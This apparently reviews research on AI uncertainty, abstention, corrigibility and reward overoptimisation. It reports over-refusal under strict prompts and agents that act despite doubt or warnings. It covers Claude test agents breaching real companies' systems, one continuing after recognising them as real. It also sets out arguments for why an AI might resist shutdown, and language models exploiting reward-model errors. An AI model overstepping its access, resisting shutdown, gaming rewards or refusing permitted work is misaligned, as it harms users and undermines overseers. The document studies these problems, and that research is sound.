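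The 5% false-alarm rate is realistic. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz say the threshold is commonly set to reject the most uncertain 5% of familiar inputs. The 95% detection rate is generous. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network caught only about 22% of house numbers at that threshold, and at that detection rate only 0.4% of alarms would be genuine. For half of all alarms to be genuine at 95% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

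Whether such a detector is worth using depends on how much time and disruption each check involves. In the example, people investigate about 54 alarms for each unfamiliar input they catch. That is worthwhile if each check takes a radiologist a minute and a miss could be fatal, but a car that braked for 5% of ordinary scenes would be undrivable. Frequent false alarms also lead operators to ignore real ones, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list reducing this "alarm fatigue" among the benefits of better anomaly detection.

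Requiring two detectors to agree would help a lot if their mistakes were independent. Two detectors with the rates above would both flag about 90 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and 250 of the 99,900 familiar ones, so 27% of the inputs flagged by both would be unfamiliar. In practice, detectors built on the same network all miss differences that the network doesn't represent. When Li and colleagues combined class probabilities with feature distances, the result did not consistently beat either method alone, because if a network's features for dogs and cats are the same, so are the probabilities it computes from them.

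## When does knowing its own uncertainty keep an agent from a harmful action?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as sending payments or deleting files. Its doubts prevent harm only if they change what it does. The agent has to judge its confidence accurately, weigh the possible harm when it decides, and act accordingly. In experiments, language models often show some doubt and go ahead anyway.

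### The decision rule

Suppose an agent can take an irreversible action that gains 1 if it is right and loses 50 if it is wrong. It can instead ask a person, which is worth 0.8 because the job still gets done but takes up the person's time. If the action has probability $p$ of being right, its expected value is

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\cdot 50=51p-50.$$

Acting beats asking only if $51p-50>0.8$, so $p$ must exceed 50.8/51, or about 99.6%. With a gain $G$, a loss $L$ and a value $V$ for asking, the general rule is to act if

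$$p>\frac{L+V}{L+G}.$$

The threshold is 90% for a loss of 1, 98.2% for a loss of 10 and 99.98% for a loss of 1,000.

Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time. If its confidence is 95%, it asks and gets 0.8. If its confidence is 99.9%, it expects 0.949 from acting, so it acts, and its actual average is 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy is under five percentage points, which would be a good result in most of the tests described so far, but here it leads the agent to act when asking would be safer.

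Calibration doesn't help if the agent gives the harm no weight. With $L=0$, the threshold falls to 80%, and an agent that is correctly 95% confident goes ahead. The result is equally bad if the agent's confidence and threshold are right but don't affect what it does.

| Agent that is right 95% of the time | Confidence | Threshold | Choice | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, counts the harm | 95% | 99.6% | Asks | 0.8 |
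| Overconfident, counts the harm | 99.9% | 99.6% | Acts | −1.55 |
| Calibrated, ignores the harm | 95% | 80% | Acts | −1.55 |
| Calibrated, counts the harm, but doesn't apply the rule | 95% | 99.6% | Acts | −1.55 |

The safe agent in the first row always asks, so it saves nobody any work. To act safely, it also needs discrimination. Suppose it can tell which 80% of its cases have a 99.9% chance of going right and which have a 75.4% chance. The average is still 95%, but the agent can now act on the easy cases and ask about the others, which raises its average score to 0.92. Calibration prevented the loss of 1.55, and discrimination adds 0.12 to the 0.8 it gets by always asking. A company would pay for that improvement even if it had no interest in safety.

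The rule also doesn't specify whose losses count. If the harm falls on someone other than the agent's user, a developer could set $L$ close to zero. A calibrated agent would then accurately estimate the harmful action's chance of success and choose it.

### Do models' decisions follow their confidence?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models apply a rule of this kind. They told ten models that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer incurs a set penalty and abstaining earns 0, and asked them to state their confidence. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only above 90.9% confidence, and with a penalty of 100, only above 99%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, from a graduate-level science test and from a set of school mathematics problems.

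The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 100. The paper describes this as a fault in its abstract but as desirable in its appendix. It is desirable, because the chance that an answer is correct doesn't depend on the penalty. The models were at fault for still answering almost every question. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

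The researchers then made the decision for the models by applying the threshold to their stated confidence. The table shows results for half of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by one plus the penalty.

| Model | Average confidence | Expected calibration error | Score, own decisions | Score, rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 50.6% | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
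| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76.1% | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67.0% | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 |

Enforcing the rule helped all ten models, so their stated confidence contained information that they weren't using in their decisions. But all ten still scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question, because the rule can't correct overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash's own decisions matched its stated confidence most often, 62% of the time, but it gained the least from enforcement because its confidence was so inaccurate.

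Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever internal estimate guides its choices. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) supports that possibility, reporting that the confidence of Google's Gemma 27B, after recalibration on separate questions, predicted when the model would abstain. Without instructions, the model tended to abstain when its recalibrated confidence fell below 38.6%. When the instructions set a threshold, it responded to both the threshold and its confidence, but gave its confidence only about two thirds of the proper weight.

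The two findings are compatible. Wang and colleagues told their models the penalty but not the threshold it implies, so the models had to work that out themselves, whereas Gemma only had to compare its confidence with a given number. Wording also matters, since GPT-5 mini hardly responded to these penalties but abstained far more often when Zong and colleagues gave it points for "I don't know" and added principles about honesty. Confidence can influence a model's decisions, but not reliably enough for developers to depend on it.

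Even a model that responds perfectly to a threshold needs accurate confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule equivalent to that of Kalai and colleagues, and cautions that the rule gives the model an incentive but does not ensure that the model's confidence matches its true chance of success.

### Telling agents to quit

An agent's mistakes can do damage, whereas a wrong exam answer only loses points. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, including bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Each request was harmless but left out something important. Another language model rated every run from 0 to 3 for safety and from 0 to 3 for helpfulness.

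In one task, the user asks the agent to withdraw all of their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With the ordinary prompt, the agent assumes the first one is correct and sends the money. With a prompt that says the agent may quit at any time, it recognises the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. A third prompt says the agent must quit if it can't rule out harm or needs more information, unless it has a safe way to continue. With that prompt, it stops and asks which address to use.

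Across all tasks, permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling agents that they must quit in certain situations raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. With this instruction, the six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open models gained about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act", which clear instructions can overcome.

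The study didn't measure confidence or calibration, so it can't show whether the agents became better judges of risk or only more cautious. The safety score can't show this either, because a run gets the full 3 points if the agent makes no risky call, and an agent that quit every task immediately would score perfectly. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of tasks under the strict prompt, and its score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. If it had quit the same share of tasks at random, before doing anything, and handled the rest as before, it would have scored 2.45. By the same calculation, eight of the 11 models that quit any tasks would have scored higher by quitting at random. They may still have chosen the right tasks to quit, since an agent may take a risky step before it quits, but the score doesn't measure how well they chose.

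The small loss of helpfulness is weak evidence of good judgement about when to quit, because the rating model must have counted many refusals as helpful. Claude 4 Sonnet's average helpfulness was still 1.03. If the tasks it quit had scored 0, the rest would have needed an average of 3.7 on a scale that ends at 3. Crediting refusals may be fair when the request is ambiguous. But every task in the test was chosen for its hidden risks, so an agent that also quits routine work would not have scored lower for it.

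### Better judgement or more caution?

A test must include tasks that the agent should carry out, or it can't distinguish judgement from caution. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version but not in the other, where something makes acting wrong, such as a missing parameter, contradictory instructions, a broken tool or a "do not delete" label. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

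Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of pairs, but it was statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain.

Liu and colleagues then used a standard measure from psychology to separate the power to tell the two kinds of task apart from the general readiness to act:

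$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The measure $d'$ shows how well an agent distinguishes tasks it should abstain from and tasks it should act on. It equals $z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$, where the hit rate is the share of should-abstain tasks on which the agent abstains, the false-alarm rate is the share of should-act tasks on which it abstains, and $z$ converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. An agent that becomes more cautious abstains more often on both kinds of task, which can leave $d'$ unchanged. The models' $d'$ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.76 and 0.93 if the bell-curve assumption holds.

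To see what a cautionary prompt changes, the researchers reran three models with a strict instruction to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to refuse if any check failed.

| Model | Prompt | Should act: correct | Should abstain: correct | Both correct | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ordinary | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 1.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 1.90 |
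| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ordinary | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 1.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 1.77 |

Claude Opus 4.7 became more cautious but no better at telling the tasks apart. DeepSeek and Gemini became both more cautious and better at telling them apart, probably because the instruction named the same problems that the benchmark contains. A milder sentence that only permitted the models to ask or decline made all three abstain more, but it raised $d'$ by only 0.03 for DeepSeek, 0.06 for Claude and 0.23 for Gemini, all within the margin of error of a single measurement. So most of the gain that Bonagiri and colleagues saw from permission to quit alone probably came from caution. Their strict prompt may have done more than increase caution, since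 it also listed situations to look for.

In the scenarios where the problem appears only during the task, 74% of failures came after the warning had appeared in a tool's output, when the agent had access to the information it needed. Liu and colleagues call this a failure of compliance rather than awareness, which slightly overstates the finding, because the model may not have registered a warning that was in the log. In some cases it clearly had. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content.

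The possible harm also seemed to have little effect on whether the models refused. Of the tasks they should have abstained from, they refused 63.0% of those that would have changed something in the simulated world and 62.0% of those that only asked for a report. An agent that followed the decision rule would require more confidence before making an irreversible change, but seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

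Liu and colleagues conclude that abstention is largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so more capable models won't close the gap on their own. Their main evidence is that, within each model, success on one half of a pair hardly predicts success on the other, with an average correlation of −0.10. But this doesn't show whether more capable models are better at abstaining. They often are, though not reliably. The ability to tell the tasks apart, measured by $d'$, rises from 1.49 to 2.06 between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 1.37 to 1.78 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek's newer model scored only slightly higher than its older one (1.32 against 1.27) and was much readier to act, and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.

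### The cost of abstaining too often

The strict prompt made Claude Opus 4.7 abstain correctly on another 13.9% of the tasks that called for it, but also made it fail another 19.7% of the tasks it should have done. Half of the benchmark's tasks call for abstention. If only one in 100 did in ordinary use, the prompt would prevent about 14 wrong actions and lose about 1,950 useful ones in every 10,000 tasks. It would be worthwhile only if a wrong action did at least 140 times as much harm as a lost task.

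With a gain of 1 and a loss of 50, the strict prompt fails that test if nobody picks up the declined tasks. If a person does, so that asking is still worth 0.8, a needless question loses only 0.2, while a prevented error saves 50.8. The ratio is then 254, and the strict prompt is worth using. This calculation overstates the benefit because it treats every failure to abstain as a harmful action. In about 18% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it did nothing harmful but failed to tell the user about the problem.

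Whether caution is worthwhile therefore depends on both the agent and who is available to help. Stopping can also do harm, so refusal is a safe default only when doing nothing is safe. If a patient needs treatment or a pipe is leaking, and the harm from waiting for an answer makes $V$ equal to −5, the threshold for acting drops from 99.6% to 88.2%. An agent that stops after cancelling one flight and before booking the next may leave its user worse off than if it had never started or had finished the job.

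### Confidence in the wrong goal

An agent can be sure of its next step because it is pursuing the wrong goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent earns points by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept running right. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

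The researchers let the agent ask a mentor for help whenever its uncertainty about its next move passed a threshold. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. They tried five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels and compared them at equal rates of asking. Help improved the results with every measure, even when the agent rarely asked. But asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when uncertain.

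The agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Until then it had little reason for doubt, because running right had always worked. Its probabilities were about which move to make next, so even if they had been perfectly calibrated for the goal it had learned, they would not have included the chance that the goal was wrong.

A detector of unusual images, applied to the agent's internal features, did no better than calling the mentor at random. To find out why, the researchers trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when the mentor should take over. One received the game's images and called the mentor in 11.4% of the moments when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and called the mentor more often when the coin was absent, usually near ledges. This suggests that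 the agent's features hardly represented the coin. The network that gave dogs and cats the same features failed for a similar reason.

CoinRun is a small test, and it didn't count the mentor's time, which favours frequent random requests. A language model already has a concept of a coin, so missing features are a less likely cause of failure. But it can still be justifiably confident that a command will delete a folder and wrong about whether the user wanted it deleted. To prevent that error, the model has to be uncertain about what people want.

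### From single steps to whole tasks

Calibration on each step doesn't ensure calibration on a whole task. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps per task, gives each one 99% confidence and is right on 99% of them. If the errors are independent, it completes 60.5% of tasks without a mistake. If the errors are concentrated in as few tasks as possible, it completes 99% without a mistake, and if no task contains more than one error, it completes 50%. The agent's confidence in its steps is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so a user can't work out from it alone which rate to expect.

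Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and find that errors at different steps are linked in real runs. They tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and checked at several points how well confidence matched success. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Confidence that can't beat this baseline gives little information about how a particular task is going.

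Lin and colleagues also found that pooling all the checkpoints can hide overconfidence late in a run. For example, suppose an agent gives 80% confidence at 1,000 checkpoints, and succeeds in 84% of the 900 early cases but only 44% of the 100 late ones. It succeeds 80% of the time overall, so it looks calibrated, but its confidence in the late cases is 36 points too high. An agent that sends a payment or deletes files at the end of its run would then be overconfident when a mistake does the most harm.

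A warning must also come before the harmful action, so one attached to the final answer is too late if the damage happened at step 12. Lin and colleagues argue that the useful quantity is how much an intervention now would change the outcome, which can differ from the chance of failure. For example, a task that will fail whatever anyone does has a high chance of failure, but checking it again would not help.

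### What calibration cannot certify

The rule for the irreversible action asks for an error rate below 0.4%, and higher stakes ask for less. It takes a lot of evidence to show that an agent meets such a standard. If its true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases would be $0.999^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 3{,}000.$$

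An evaluator needs about 3,000 cases without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that an agent's error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If there is one error, the evaluator needs about 4,700 cases. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million cases without an error. Only cases in which the agent was confident enough to act count towards these totals, and they must resemble the cases it will meet in use.

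These figures also describe an average, which can hide a rare group of errors, as it did for the classifier that got all 100 unfamiliar images wrong. Suppose an agent gives 99.9% confidence to each of 10,000 actions, and its only ten mistakes fall among 100 actions of one rare kind. It is right only 90% of the time on those. If a right action gains 1 and a mistake loses 50, each rare action has an expected value of −4.1, but the agent takes them all because it is 99.9% confident in each. An evaluator could find the problem by checking that kind of action separately, but would have to think of doing so. Standard conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach statistical guarantees to a model's outputs, has the same limit, because it guarantees only how often the outputs are right on average, for data like those used to set it up.

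Copies of one agent may also make the same mistake at once because they can share a false belief. If a thousand copies each act once a day, a 0.1% error rate could mean one wrong action a day, or a thousand wrong actions on one day in every thousand. Calibration is the same in both cases, but an organisation can usually recover more easily from the first.

Realistic tests are hard to arrange because collecting thousands of cases would mean letting an agent take irreversible actions on real systems. Developers use simulations instead, so the results apply to real systems only if the agent behaves the same way there.

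### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm running the tests had left the environment connected. Anthropic was looking for such cases because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own test agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

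Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) gives the clearest evidence of what the models took to be real or permitted. In the most serious incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 entered the real company's systems in four runs. In two of them, it wrongly concluded that the test's designers had included the company on purpose. A false statement in the instructions made this mistake about permission easier to make.

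Anthropic also described this as the only incident in which a model continued after judging that it was probably in a real environment. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* likewise reports that the model's written reasoning showed it had recognised real systems. A lack of doubt about what was real therefore cannot explain why that model continued. By contrast, *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that an internal research model stopped once it recognised a real production system.

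The incidents therefore include a case where the model misjudged what was allowed, a case where it judged correctly but continued, and a case where it judged correctly and stopped. None of the accounts gives the probabilities the models assigned, so they don't establish whether the models were miscalibrated. Given its instructions, a model could reasonably have been 95% confident that everything it could see belonged to the test, and still have needed to stop because of the 5% chance that something didn't. SC Media notes that the models were running without the safeguards that normally prevent misuse, so such behaviour may be more or less common in ordinary products.

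Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. An evaluator who checked a random 3,000 of those 141,006 runs would have had about an 88% chance of finding none of the six.

Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SC Media that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". He recommends that test environments block outgoing connections by default and log every attempt. Such a block would have stopped Claude Opus 4.7 both when it misjudged what it was allowed to do and when it recognised that a system was real but carried on.

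## Does uncertainty about what people want make a system safer?

A system that is unsure what people want can gain by letting them stop it. This gain shrinks as the system becomes more certain, and it can disappear if people make mistakes or if the right goal isn't among those the system considers. Tests on language models show a similar limit. Combining several learned estimates of what people want removes the errors on which the estimates disagree, but not the errors they share.

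### Doubt about facts and doubt about the goal

A travel assistant can be uncertain about a fact, such as whether a hotel has a free room, or about its objective, such as whether its user wants to pay the room's price. It can be calibrated about both. If it assigns a 90% chance that the user wants the booking in each of 1,000 cases, the user should turn out to want it in about 900 of them. Checking this requires someone who can judge afterwards whether the action was wanted, so it works for hotel bookings but hardly for a single decision that permanently changes the world.

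In standard reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the agent takes it as given. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent that is unsure of its reward function but can't learn more about it behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were certain. If an action is worth 10 or −8 with equal probability, the agent takes it, just as it would take one worth 1 for sure. Doubt about the objective affects behaviour only if the agent expects to learn more or gives extra weight to the bad possibilities.

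### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, a robot works for a human's benefit but doesn't know the value $U$ of an action it is considering. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. The table shows what the human receives from each choice.

| Robot's choice | Human presses the off switch | Human lets the robot continue |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once, bypassing the human | $U$ | $U$ |
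| Proposes the action and waits | 0 | $U$ |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human who knows $U$ stops the robot only if $U$ is negative. Waiting therefore turns every bad outcome into 0 and leaves the good ones alone. If the action looks good on average, the robot's gain from waiting is the expected loss that it avoids:

$$\Delta = P(U<0)\cdot\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0].$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives any probability to the action being harmful.

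Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel, whose value to the user could be anything from −40 to 60 with equal probability. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user approves 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, again with equal probability, booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5. The assistant still has a reason to ask, unless the delay reduces the value of asking by more than 0.5.

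Users' mistakes can remove it too. Neth supposes that the user has a small chance of giving the wrong answer, perhaps because of a misheard word or self-deception. The table gives the error rate above which booking without asking is the better choice. The last row extends the example to an even more confident assistant.

| Possible value of the hotel | Chance that the user doesn't want it | Book without asking | Ask a user who never errs | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
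|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Overriding a fallible person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. But an agent that is confident without good reason will, by the same calculation, override people who are right. Safety therefore depends on the agent being calibrated about the objective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this as one of two requirements, the other being a human whose interventions are informative. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when people are only partly rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though the table shows that uncertainty may not be enough.

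Neth concludes more broadly that once people can err, whether the robot defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, and these are presumably as hard to get right as the reward. This weakens the game's original appeal, which was that designers who couldn't write down the right reward could rely on the robot to defer anyway. Caution can also make an agent less willing to ask. Neth notes that under some decision theories that give special weight to bad outcomes, an agent can refuse free information because the information might mislead it.

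### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer's reward function can itself be a clue to what the designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. If $w^*$ is the intended reward, the probability that the designer writes $\tilde{w}$ is

$$P(\tilde{w}\mid w^*)\propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

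Here $\phi(\xi)$ describes a route $\xi$, for example by how many squares of grass it crosses. The average is over the routes that the written reward would produce in the training environment, and $\beta$ is the designer's assumed skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

The researchers tested this in Lavaland, a grid that a robot crosses to reach a target. The training maps contained dirt and grass, and the designer's reward favoured dirt. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. Every possible score for lava produces the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the written reward contains no information about how lava should be scored. The robot becomes fairly sure of the score for grass but stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

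The robot acts on that doubt by sampling several plausible rewards and picking the route with the best worst-case result. Suppose a lava square might be worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and crossing it avoids a detour that lowers the reward by 1. On average, the shortcut scores 1 more than the detour, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. In the worst case, the shortcut scores 9 less, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

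The cautious robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had only raw measurements of each square and no way to label lava. All the methods did much worse when the robot first classified squares into the known terrain types. The literal robot then had a fair chance of classifying some lava as the target. The cautious robots had more difficulty inferring the intended reward, because the routes they used to infer it depended on the classified terrain and not directly on the raw measurements.

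The experiment counted only how often the robots touched lava, so a robot that avoided everything new would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases. They also found that worst-case planning depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Adding a constant to every option's reward under one possible reward function changes nothing for a robot that maximises the average, but it can change the cautious robot's choice, so someone still has to decide which default is safe.

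### When the right goal is missing

Inverse reward design works only if the robot assigns some probability to a reward close to the intended one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a robot does not. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a machine helps a person while working out the person's goals.

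In Carey's example, an action is worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error makes the system calculate $2+52\theta$ instead. The action then looks better than the alternative for either value of $\theta$, so the system takes it whatever the person does, even if they instruct it to shut down. In half of those cases, $\theta$ is 1 and the action loses 50. These losses lower the average value by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases combined can add.

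The faulty system gives each value of $\theta$ the right probability. This calibration doesn't help, because the system is wrong about what $\theta$ means and represents no uncertainty about that meaning.

Programming the system to obey every shutdown instruction works only until it finds a way to avoid situations in which anyone can give one. Rewarding the system for shutting down works if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its total reward, but fails if avoiding it would slightly increase that reward. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

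Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* contains a related argument that doesn't require a bug. Suppose a system thinks two goals are equally likely to be the right one. Measured by the right goal, it would score 100 by pursuing that goal, 0 by pursuing the other and 50 by dividing its effort. If it shut down, people would score 60 without it. Shutting down is the best of these options, but the system could also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then score 100. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure.

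If one of the two goals is right, people end up with 100 instead of 60, so resisting does them no harm by that measure. Resisting becomes dangerous when both goals are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks for their favourite colour, then fills the universe with paperclips of that colour.

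Russell replied there that an AI could be certain of such a goal only if its designers had given every better one zero probability. If it started with a broad range of possible goals, it would keep asking permission and choosing cautious actions. Even if that range left out the exact goal, he added, a close substitute might give people 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered that a system stops asking when further evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to settle on goals far from human values.

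According to Astral Codex Ten, the disagreement is about whether an AI's model of human wishes could be wrong in a way that evidence can't correct. A result in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) supports part of Yudkowsky's case. If a person's best action under one goal is also a best action under another, seeing the person take it can't make the system certain of the true goal. If exactly the same actions are best under both goals, the system can't learn anything about which one is true by watching. The result shows that the system can stop learning before it identifies the true goal, but not that its beliefs at that point would be terribly wrong.

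Russell's 99.9% assumes that a goal close to the true one leads to an outcome nearly as good, which is much of what Yudkowsky disputes. A goal could match human wishes almost entirely and still omit one thing that people can't live without. People also want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake, and a system's doubt about its objective is least reliable when their mistake is about what the system should doubt.

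Some researchers therefore look for ways to make systems obedient without relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of separately specified goals in a version of the off-switch game, including a penalty tied to keeping the off switch working. *The Veto Variable* describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference between shorter and longer runs. These agents would not need to be uncertain about their objective.

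### Disagreement between learned reward models

Developers of language models already work with an uncertain estimate of what people want. They train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If this training goes on too long, it leads to what researchers call overoptimisation, where the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors and its score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

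An ensemble of reward models can reveal some of the errors. Suppose five models score one answer 9, 2, 1, 2 and 1, and all score another 2.5. A language model trained against only the first would learn to give the first answer. The average also favours it, at 3, because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score, which gives 1 against 2.5. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

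$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda\cdot\text{variance}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first answer gets 3 − 0.5 × 9.2 = −1.6 and the second keeps its 2.5.

Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained ensembles of five smaller ones to imitate it. In some tests, a quarter of the training labels were reversed. They first had a language model write up to 12,500 answers per question and picked the one with the highest score. Both cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, but averaging did not when labels were reversed. The chosen answers scored about 30% higher on the large model than those chosen with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when labels were reversed.

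With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for straying from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

The reward models in each of these ensembles started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a more varied set. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task on human preferences or similar data. The 25 reward models of each size for a task were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. Yet two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best, and the same was true of dialogue replies. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning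 moved the answers further from the reward models' training data.

Ensembles beat single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best, but some errors remained because every member made them. For example, language models trained to write factually consistent summaries made them too short, those trained for overall summary quality made them too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. If all five reward models overrate long summaries, their scores agree and neither cautious rule has any effect. Coste and colleagues' experiment could not reveal mistakes that human judges make, because it treated the large model's verdict as correct by definition.

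Later work has built ensembles that need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three separate output layers also reduces overoptimisation. But the three share nearly everything else, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that they would share more of their errors too. A larger model again served as the judge, so the experiments could not reveal errors in human judgement. The problem was still open in late 2025, when *UMM-RM* (2025) listed ensembles among the main defences and warned that methods based on a single reward model can still inherit systematic biases.

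### Planning for the worst plausible case

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter defined an idealised agent that is even more cautious. It considers a set of plausible models of the world, each of which also predicts reward, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person, and learn from the result.

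Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. If it is pessimistic enough, it is also very likely never to cause a kind of event that hasn't happened before. These guarantees assume that the agent's range of models covers the real world, and its definition ignores limits on computing power. The agent also asks its mentor less and less often, so its deference fades, as in the off-switch game, leaving its pessimism as the remaining safeguard.

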